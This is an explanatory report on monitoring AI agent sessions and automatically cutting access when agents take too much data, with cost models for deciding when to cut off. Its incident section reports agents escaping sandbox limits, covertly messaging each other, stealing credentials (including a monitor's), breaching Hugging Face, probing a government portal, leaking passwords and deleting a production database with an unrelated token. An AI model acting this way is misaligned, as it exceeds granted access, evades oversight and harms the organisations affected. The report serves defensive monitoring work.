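# Monitoring AI agent sessions and automatically cutting off access when they take too much data

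## Agent sessions, their permissions and what counts as taking too much data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as database queries or file downloads, over many steps. Companies connect agents to customer databases, mailboxes, document stores and code repositories so they can work without a person approving every step. An agent with this access can read far more data than its task requires, and can do so before a security team has time to respond. Session monitoring means recording what an agent does during a run and comparing it with what the task requires. Automatic cut-off means that software limits or ends the agent's access, without waiting for a person, when its activity appears to exceed those requirements.

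A *session* is one continuous run of an agent on a task, including the credentials and permissions the agent holds during that run. A *credential* is a password, key, or token that the agent presents to show that it may connect. A *token* is a string of characters that a login service issues and other systems accept. A *tool call* is a single request from the agent to an outside system, including its arguments and the data that comes back.

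Suppose a company runs a support agent that answers customers' questions by reading from a database of 200,000 customer records. It runs 5,000 sessions a day, each lasting up to 20 minutes. The median session reads 12 records, and the mean pace is about one record a minute. The 99th percentile is 60 records and the 99.9th is 150, so about 50 sessions a day read more than 60 records and about 5 read more than 150. The agent also has an export call that returns 200 records, which is more than almost any ordinary session reads in total. It can make five of these calls a second, so it could read 1,000 records a second and the whole database in 200 seconds.

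### One tool call, from the model to the database and back

When a customer asks an agent why last month's bill went up, the model produces structured text that names a tool, such as a customer lookup, and gives its arguments, such as the customer's number. A program around the model, called the client, sends this request to a server in front of the database. The model has no direct connection to the database. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In the sequence described in MCP's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a result, the client passes it to the model, and the model uses the new data to choose its next step.

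Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an optional part of the standard, the client attaches an access token to every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and meant for that server. A token also has scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation it covers, such as reading files. The server refuses a token that has expired or whose scope is too narrow; otherwise it runs the query and returns the record. When the agent works for a particular user, the user approves the connection in a browser window, and a login service then issues the token. This approval may happen only once. The standard recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the form of that control to the system's developers.

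None of this checking covers the task. A valid token identifies the caller, and its scopes define what kind of request that caller may make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that each call should be authorized separately, based on whether the action falls within what the person delegated. A server that receives only a token and a customer number can't determine that.

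It can't detect the session either. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the session identifier from the standard, because developers wanted servers that were more reliable and easier to scale. Each request is now independent, so monitoring can track a session only if the operator's own software labels the calls that belong together. Without those labels, the thousand calls that would export the support agent's entire database appear as separate, valid requests for 200 records each.

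### Where an agent's permissions come from

An agent gets its authority either from a user, who delegates it to the agent to act on their behalf, or through its own account, which the company manages (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*).

Delegating a user's access to an agent is quick to set up. Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, describes agents that log in as its customers' users and inherit their roles. But Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* points out that an employee's permissions may have accumulated over years. An agent that the employee starts can inherit all of them, including those unrelated to its task.

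Parkinson and colleagues work through an example on GitHub, a site where developers keep their code. A user connects a coding assistant with an older type of access token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

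Giving the agent its own account doesn't remove the problem. Somebody has to choose permissions that cover every task the agent might get, and these will usually exceed what any one task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure describes cloud identities generally, so it shows how broadly permissions are granted more than how agents behave. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as an open question how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

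Some of this excess access is hard to avoid. The support agent must be able to open any of the 200,000 customers' records because any customer may write in, but that is far more access than a session that will read 12 records needs. Limits set in advance can reduce the excess, but a monitor still has to watch how the agent uses the access that remains.

### Over-reach, and what it is not

*Over-reach* is reading or copying more data than the task needs, whether or not the permissions allow it and whatever the cause. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, uses a different term, "privilege compromise", for when an agent gains more access rights than its function requires. An agent can hold excessive rights without over-reaching if it doesn't use them.

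A *mass download* is over-reach in volume, where one session or several related ones collect far more records or files than the work requires. *Exfiltration* is moving data out of the systems where it is allowed to be. The support agent could do either without the other.

| What the support agent does | Over-reach | Exfiltration | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports all 200,000 records for a database migration that its owner ordered | No | No | No |
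| Exports all 200,000 records to find one misspelt name, and leaves the copy on a company server | Yes | No | No |
| Looks up the right record and emails it to the wrong person | No | Yes | No |
| Follows an outsider's planted instruction to export everything and send it away | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The migration row is difficult for anyone who monitors by counting, because its calls can look exactly like those of the search for the misspelt name. Only knowledge of the task distinguishes them. A high count is therefore evidence of over-reach but can't be used to define it.

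Over-reach matters even before any data leaves the organization, partly because the agent keeps what it has read. Parkinson and colleagues note that information stays in an agent's context (the text the model is working from) after the permission used to obtain it has ended. An agent that has lost access to a database can therefore still use an email tool to send out what it read there.

### Four causes

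An agent can take too much data simply because its task is badly specified. If a manager tells the support agent to find out why customers are unhappy and sets no limit, the agent could reasonably read every record. The Australian guidance lists ambiguous tasks as a common source of unintended behaviour. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on agent identity, says that agents with broad instructions "can unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal.

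An agent may also widen its search when something blocks it. Two rules in the Model Context Protocol, though sensible, encourage this to a degree by prompting another attempt after a refusal. Clients should pass tool errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, and a client acting for a user should request a wider permission scope when it is refused because its current one is too narrow.

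*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do. The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task, three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Any one of the six tools was enough to do the job. They then made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with permissions. Six of eleven models chose a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%. It chose the high-privilege tool at the outset in 5 of those cases, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, so about nine in ten followed a failure.

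These experiments counted tool choices, not records read, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The closest category to over-reach, which Yang and colleagues call data over-exposure, ranged from 1% of scenarios for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It would be rash to apply any single rate to a live system. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), a follow-up that tested eight models on the same scenarios, found that displaying each tool's privilege level cut needless high-privilege choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, though half of them remained even in that best case.

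Hidden instructions are the third cause. A model reads its instructions and other material as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence planted in an email or a web page for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a customer's message to the support agent might contain a line telling it to export all accounts. The credentials used in such a case are all genuine. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

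Finally, if someone steals the agent's credentials, the agent itself may not be involved in taking the data. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, and according to the NIST article, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who finds the support agent's token can run the export from another machine, and the database will record the agent's name. Invalidating the token stops both the thief and the agent, whereas pausing the agent's program stops only the agent.

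### Why monitoring built for people fits agents badly

Security teams already have software that profiles each employee's usual account activity and flags departures from it, such as a login at a strange hour or an unusually large download. Several assumptions behind these profiles fail for agents.

An agent can take data much faster than an employee can. An employee copying a customer database through a support screen needs days, and somebody may notice before the copying is finished. At full speed, the support agent reads 60,000 times faster than its average. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agentic processes can run faster than people can monitor them.

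Agents also run many sessions in parallel. If the support agent's 5,000 daily sessions are spread evenly and all last the full 20 minutes, about 70 are running at any moment, and together they read about 70 records a minute. If one session reads 200 records in its 20 minutes, which is more than 99.9% of sessions read, it adds about ten records a minute to the total. That increase could easily go unnoticed in a profile of the whole account. Activity outside working hours isn't a useful warning sign either, because the agent is expected to answer customers at night.

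When an agent logs in as an employee, the log records its queries under the employee's name, so an investigator can't readily tell which ones the person made. The Australian guidance describes how actions under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. Snowflake has added columns to its audit records that show which identified agent ran each query, and Booth and colleagues want logs in general to link actions to the agents that took them.

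Agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect, because they can provide far more data for a statistical description of normal behavior. A company may have only one employee in a given post, with a few months of erratic history to learn from, while the support agent does the same job 5,000 times a day. Those sessions will still vary, since identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions.

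### Alerts and containment

An *alert* is a message sent so that a person will look at something, and it doesn't stop anything by itself. *Containment* is any action that limits what a session can still do, such as slowing it, pausing it, narrowing its permissions, blocking its traffic or revoking its credentials so that other systems refuse them. Products and policies often call both "response", which hides the difference that matters most here. The Australian guidance recommends monitoring and, separately, rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

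Suppose the support agent starts its export and an alert goes out one second later. If an analyst opens the alert after ten minutes, which would be quick in many organisations, the agent will have finished copying the database 6 minutes and 40 seconds earlier. If software contains the session ten seconds after the export starts, the agent will have 10,000 records, or 5% of the database. The number of records copied before containment takes effect is the *loss before cut-off*, and it grows by 1,000 for every second of delay. Containment may take effect some time after somebody orders it. According to Help Net Security, some organisations can revoke a credential immediately but need more time to end the session that was using it.

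An *inline check*, which runs before a tool call or before the release of its result, can prevent any loss from the export by refusing the first call. The simplest such check would refuse any call that takes a session past 150 records. On an ordinary day, it would also stop about five support sessions that were doing legitimate work. Each of those is a *wrongful cut-off* that leaves a customer waiting.

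## Cases in which agents were stopped late

The ten-minute delay assumed for the analyst watching the support agent is short compared with what has happened in practice. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised three alerts about the company's own agents. Staff looked into the first and let the agents continue. The second came after the agents had brought down an internal service. After the third, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping them. In three other cases, no alert went out. An Australian government agency learned of an agent's visit twelve weeks later, a coding assistant sent passwords to an outside service for three weeks, and another coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

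### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software, including with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find a weakness in a program and exploit it. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they shared an internal service, Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in separate runs began leaving notes for one another on this service in May, which nobody had intended. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the agents had a message board.

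On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which something tries many network connections in turn to see which work. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The alert therefore reached the right people promptly, and they identified the right source. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but it is understandable. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack things, so a network scan during the test looks like part of the task. The responders also seem not to have known how much access the agents had gained. Agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and OpenAI describes finding the evidence only on 5 July.

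The agents' activity continued for another week and was so heavy that Artifactory failed late on 4 July. The earlier alert had not led to containment, but the outage did. On 5 July responders found an account and scripts that the agents had planted, took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had a rebuilt version running early the next morning, blocked the weak points they had found and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

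Stopping the run on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented what followed. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July and cleaned up the service with some care, but still lost control of them within a day or so of restarting. The repairs did not remove the agents' reasons for attacking the service. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An earlier pause would have helped mainly by giving someone time to discover that the agents were mostly discussing unsolved tasks.

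### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, whereas the support agent makes that many calls in just over half a minute when exporting at full speed.

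The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July and kept their access until Monday afternoon. The incident was slow by software standards, although the activity was uneven, and a person who had checked on Saturday morning could have prevented most of it. According to OpenAI, while the agents had access they ran code on 41 production workers, collected credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data, including one file of 731 megabytes.

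According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate security signals from the daily noise, and it detected the intrusion by correlating several of those signals. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive cloud command in the intrusion was only a simulated run, so there was no outage like the one that had exposed the agents at OpenAI.

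The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Since much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, the change suggests that at least some signals went unread until somebody came in. The disclosure doesn't establish how long they went unread.

### The alert of 19 July

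When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, whose evaluations were still running, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls. OpenAI's record of events allows a fairly exact account of the consequences of the delay.

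| 19 July, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the test problem it was working on |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

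The agents read 956 secrets, which are credentials that programs use to reach other systems. These are part of the loss before cut-off, and they included the credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Stopping the runs within two and a half hours would probably have prevented that. Five hours and 34 minutes is a respectable time for a human team that has to interpret an ambiguous alert on a Sunday, but the support agent could copy its whole database 100 times in that period.

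OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Ending the agents' activity took longer. Responders deleted the new administrator account eight hours after an agent created it. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

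OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since told its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### A visit that nobody noticed for eight weeks

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved public and non-public data from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal lets researchers create reports from aggregate figures. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed at the time.

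Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest of the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, roughly eight weeks after the agent's visit, following a review of billions of past agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability.

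By then the session had already ended. Little harm seems to have followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

It is unclear whether the agent bypassed anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it had found a way around blocks that kept refusing its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. However, OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, and had used it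 to read parts of internal program files. Both accounts could be partly right, since a site can let everybody in without a password and still have a flaw that exposes more than its owner intended.

The agent didn't need a server's internal program files to research medical spending, so reading them was over-reach even if the site left them open. A monitor could have flagged the requests by comparing them with the agent's task, without determining whether there had been a hack.

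Some traces of similar activity were public. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used records from the web service urlquery to show that agents probed another Australian health body and two American sites in May and June. Transluce linked these agents to groups already attributed to OpenAI, but did not publish its analysis until September.

The Medicare case is better evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps than that OpenAI was unable to see what its agents were doing. OpenAI was monitoring some of its agents, but by its own account it had concentrated more on employees' coding sessions than on research runs. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, therefore goes a little far in concluding that if a well-resourced AI laboratory can't see its own agent probing an outside system, other companies should assume that they can't either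 without dedicated monitoring.

### Ten sessions and one file of passwords

The next case is much more ordinary and probably more relevant to most companies. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business-reporting service.

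An AI assistant needed one line of a file containing passwords but read the whole file. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, it did this in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. Later, while working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer (the settings that programs there share) and exposed more passwords. In that session, its output acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

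TechRadar doesn't mention any alert from the company's own systems, or any step by the company to stop the sessions or change the passwords. The finding comes from NordLayer, a vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions. Because the company is anonymous, the story depends on NordLayer's word, and NordLayer benefits from telling it. The account is still plausible, because an assistant that runs on a hosted model has to send what it reads to the model's provider, and people often put passwords in configuration files.

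A limit on volume would have been useless here because each session read only a single small file. The assistant also had permission to open it. A monitor would have had to detect either the kind of data in the file or the repetition of the same unnecessary read. Detecting the kind of data could have allowed a cut-off after the first session, which would have avoided nine of the ten disclosures. Detecting repetition would have taken at least two sessions. Preventing the first disclosure would have required an inline check, because the passwords left the company as soon as the assistant read them.

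### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Although the agent deleted data rather than downloading it, this is the clearest public example of how little time there can be to stop an agent. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, it then found a token unrelated to its task and used it to send a delete command to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

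The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the incident took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the database. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* adds that the deletion was a single call, which Railway's interface ran without requiring confirmation. There was therefore no series of suspicious calls to add up, and nobody could have answered an alert in time. Software that examined each call after it finished would also have been too late, so only an inline check could have blocked the deletion.

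Railway later recovered the data. Its web dashboard had always given customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway has now extended the same delay to deletions requested by programs. The support agent, however, can export 9,000 customer records in nine seconds, and nobody can reliably retrieve a copy once it is outside the company.

### The missing case

None of these incidents involved an agent copying a large store of data at once using only the permissions its owner gave it, as the support agent would in its export. The agents at OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on stolen or forged credentials, and the coding assistant had permission but took very little at a time. No documented case of such a mass download was found for this report, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company whose agent copies too many records inside its own systems may have no duty to tell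 anyone, and may not know about it if it has no monitoring.

TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* describes a fairly similar case, found by the security company Glow. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that a visual change to software worked. The agents couldn't attach screenshots to a private project in the usual way, so they put them in public repositories where reviewers could see them. Glow counted more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 organisations, or about 40 each on average. One large manufacturer had exposed a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team had missed this because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted to the employee's personal account. The images were still public when Glow got in touch.

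This is bulk exfiltration only when the images are added up across companies, because each session posted just a few. The argument that cut-off should be automatic because agents act so fast therefore rests more on what their tools can do, and on PocketOS, than on recorded cases of databases being copied in minutes.

### How often companies notice in time

Surveys suggest that late detection is normal. Delinea (2026), which sells access controls for people and AI agents, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 87% said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Clubic's report on the same survey adds that about three quarters of that 87% had confirmed the access, so the others only suspected it.

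Only 19% of the organisations surveyed noticed an agent's over-reach as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer. The support agent needs 200 seconds to copy its database. Help Net Security reports from the same survey that 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, so in many organisations an agent may still have access when someone notices the over-reach.

A smaller survey, which Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security, asked about containment as well as detection. Cequence sells protection for agents and the interfaces they use. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the sample as 202 IT and security leaders. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps.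 A company that needed four minutes would count among the 32%, even though the support agent's export would already be over.

About 4% of the organisations in Cequence's survey first learned of the problem from a customer or an outside partner. Outsiders made a much larger share of the discoveries in the published cases, where a vendor found both the coding assistant's leaks and the exposed screenshots. This is probably because cases that a company discovers itself seldom become public.

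Data loss prevention software, which is meant to stop data from leaving an organisation, has existed for years, but its record is not encouraging. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisations had lost data, 16% said the software had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* adds that organisations caught just over a third of incidents only after the data had gone. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells a newer product of the same type and has an interest in showing that the older ones fail.

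The 16% also covers data loss of every kind, including employees' emails and uploads, not only losses through agents. It almost certainly understates how often blocking works, because the question asked about each organisation's most significant incident, and a blocked attempt would rarely qualify. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes part of the weakness to false positives and pressure from the business, which limit how far security teams enforce their rules. Many of these companies already own software that could block a transfer but hesitate to use it that way.

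## Whether to cut access before an alert is raised or reviewed

Companies that hesitate to let software block anything on its own need to know whether acting early does more good than harm. Discussions of this are easily confused because "early" can mean before a user complains, before a person reviews an alert, or before there is enough evidence to raise one.

### Before a complaint, a review or an alert

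If a company learns of a leak from a customer, its monitoring has failed. The company can often fix this by having somebody read alerts promptly, without automating anything.

Software can cut a session's access at the same moment it sends the alert, on the same evidence, and leave an analyst to decide afterwards whether to restore it. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes the gap in automation that this would close. Security teams have long automated much of their detection and have scripts that carry out responses, but analysts still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. That decision can be the only slow step in an otherwise automatic process.

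The most contentious proposal is to let software pause a session on weaker evidence than it would need to raise an alert, even though a pause affects a customer and an alert doesn't. Companies limit alerts mainly to save analysts' time, not to protect customers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detection software on a simulated company network and judged each method by the attacks it found within ten false alarms a day, because analysts can read only so many. A pause needn't take any of an analyst's time if the person who set the task can confirm it and let the session continue. The evidence needed for a pause should depend on how much disruption the pause causes, which may be less of a burden than having an analyst review an alert.

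### The delay formula

The loss before cut-off depends on how fast the session downloads and on four delays:

> loss = download rate × (measuring window + detection + decision + time for revocation to take effect)

The measuring window is the period over which a monitor adds up a session's reads before comparing the total with a limit. Detection is the time the software then takes to process its logs and find the excess. Decision is the wait until a person or a program orders the cut-off. The last delay runs from that order until the database rejects the session's calls. The loss can't exceed the number of records the session can reach, which is 200,000 for the support agent.

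Suppose the company counts the support agent's reads in five-minute blocks, and an export starts just as a block begins. At 1,000 records a second, the agent has the whole database after 200 seconds, which is 100 seconds before the monitor checks the total. Speeding up the other three steps wouldn't protect any records. An export that starts near the end of a block gets fewer records, but only if the steps after the block ends take seconds.

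Suppose the software counts records over ten seconds, takes one second to detect the excess, orders the cut-off at once and needs one more second to enforce it. The agent gets 12,000 records in those 12 seconds, or 6% of the database. If an analyst has to approve the cut-off and answers in three minutes, which is very fast, the loss rises to 192,000 records.

An inline check avoids these delays. With a limit of 150 records, the session gets at most 150, however fast it can download. But the check adds a short wait to every ordinary call.

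Response time also depends on how much the company includes in the response. *AIR* (2026), a system that builds incident response into the agent itself, separates the time needed to establish that an incident has occurred from the time needed to contain it and repair the damage. Containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work, because the system had to restore the agent's environment. This is a good reason to cut access first and repair the damage later.

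The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) use a related measure called attack surface minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, it measures how long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Companies can use it to decide when they must replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring, or manual review with automatic containment.

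The count of attack surface minutes starts earlier than the delays in the formula. If the support agent has had an unrestricted export call for 30 days, the company has accumulated 43,200 attack surface minutes, even if no session has ever misused the call. Copying the entire database would take just over three minutes. The measure is therefore more useful for deciding which weaknesses to fix than for timing a cut-off. Its authors acknowledge that minutes are a coarse unit for software that acts in milliseconds.

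### When a cut-off is worth its cost

The delay formula shows how much a slow response loses, but not whether a suspicion is strong enough to act on. For that, let *p* be the chance that a session is harmful, *C* the cost of a wrongful cut-off, and *L* the loss that a cut-off could still prevent. Cutting off the session has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the company pays *C* only if the session was legitimate. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Cutting off is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

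> *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Elkan (2001) derived the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in this form, with the costs of a false positive and a false negative in place of *C* and *L*. Elkan notes that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate. In the paper's illustrative figures, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%.

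Earlier security research applied similar reasoning to intrusions. *Cost Models*, part of a 2000 paper, recommends responding only when the damage would be at least as large as the cost of responding, and adds a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. *A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems* (2007) extends the comparison to pre-emptive responses.

Suppose losing the support agent's whole database would cost the company $2,000,000, or $10 a record. If wrongly pausing one session costs $50, a pause is justified when *p* is above 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. Stopping all the agent's sessions might cost $20,000, so it would be justified only if *p* were above about 1%.

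A session could plausibly exceed the threshold for pausing it, even though these thresholds look very low. About 1,825 legitimate sessions a year read more than 150 records. If one session a year tries to export the database, it will pass 150 too, so a session that passes 150 has about a 0.055% chance of being harmful. That is about 20 times the level needed to pause the session but far below the level needed to stop the whole agent. Passing 150 records would also make a poor alert, since an analyst would open about five alerts a day and find a harmful session about once a year.

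The pauses would cost $250 a day, and would pay for themselves if they prevented one complete export every 22 years. An even lower limit wouldn't necessarily be better, because *L* should include only the loss that a cut-off prevents and a later control would not. If a check at 150 records is already in place, pausing sessions at 60 can save at most another 90 records, worth $900, from each harmful session. The company would pause about 50 sessions a day instead of five, and *p* would have to be above 5% to justify it.

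The rule requires real probabilities, and monitoring software often doesn't produce them. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score that only ranks cases is not enough. The score has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred sessions rated at 1% turns out to be harmful. In Canale's simulation, the scores that combined several weak signals ranked alerts usefully but were not probabilities, and a small language model trained to review alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. A company can instead choose the cutoff score that would have produced the lowest total cost on past cases, but with one harmful session a year it will have very few cases to learn from. The estimate for the support agent could be wrong by a factor of ten and still justify a pause, but the case for a stop at 1% is much more sensitive to such errors.

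### What remains to be saved

*L* covers only the loss that a cut-off can still prevent, so it shrinks while the export runs. *Cost Models* makes a similar allowance by counting part of the damage as already done when a response begins. If every record is worth $10, the support agent's thresholds change as follows:

| Seconds since the export began | Loss still preventable | Chance needed for a $50 pause | Chance needed for a $20,000 stop |
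|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000,000 | 0.0025% | 1.0% |
| 12 | $1,880,000 | 0.0027% | 1.1% |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | 0.005% | 2.0% |
| 190 | $100,000 | 0.05% | 17% |
| 200 | $0 | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |

Waiting gives an analyst better evidence that something is wrong, but each further second of the export leaves less data to protect. After 200 seconds, stopping the session can no longer protect the database, even if the analyst is certain by then.

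There may still be good reasons to stop the agent. It might have copied the records to a company server but not yet sent them outside the company, in which case blocking its outbound traffic could prevent all the harm from exfiltration. It might also be about to start on another database. Each of these losses has its own value of *L* and can justify a cut-off even after the agent has copied the first database. However, a company that has to notify regulators and customers after any breach may incur much of its cost with the first few thousand records, so *L* could fall faster than in the table.

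### The argument and its weak points

The case for cutting access before a person reviews an alert is that agents work faster than people and nobody can undo copying, while a company can mostly undo a pause. If all of this is true, waiting for a review risks a permanent loss just to avoid some temporary inconvenience.

Copying is hard to undo once data has left the company. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. The owner can delete such files but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. Passwords are a partial exception, because replacing them makes the stolen copies useless. Over-reach is easier to undo when the data stays inside the company, where somebody can delete an unnecessary export. But a monitor that detects the first export call can't yet determine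 where the data will end up.

A pause is usually easier to reverse. If the support agent stops while looking up an invoice, it can resume a few minutes later, and the customer loses only a little time. But a pause can do lasting harm if the agent has issued a refund and not yet recorded it, or if a customer needs help before a deadline. *Cost Models* suggests that the penalty for aborting a legitimate session could be as high as the damage from a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker makes a system unavailable to its users. If a wrongful pause could cost $500,000, the threshold for pausing to prevent a $2,000,000 loss would be 20%, so a vague suspicion would no longer justify a pause.

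A company can often reduce this harm by choosing a milder response. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a simulated network and gave restricting a machine's outside access half the penalty of shutting it down. That ratio was an assumption, but a sensible one. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) works out when a system under attack should reset, defend or wait. If an attempted attack carries no penalty, the best choice is to reset if resetting has a low penalty, to defend if only defending does, and to wait if both penalties are high.

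For the support agent, slowing a suspicious session may be the best of the mild responses. If software limited the session to one record a second, most customers probably wouldn't notice, because the ordinary pace is about one a minute. Human review would become useful again, because the session could take only 1,800 records while an analyst spent 30 minutes reviewing the alert, instead of all 200,000.

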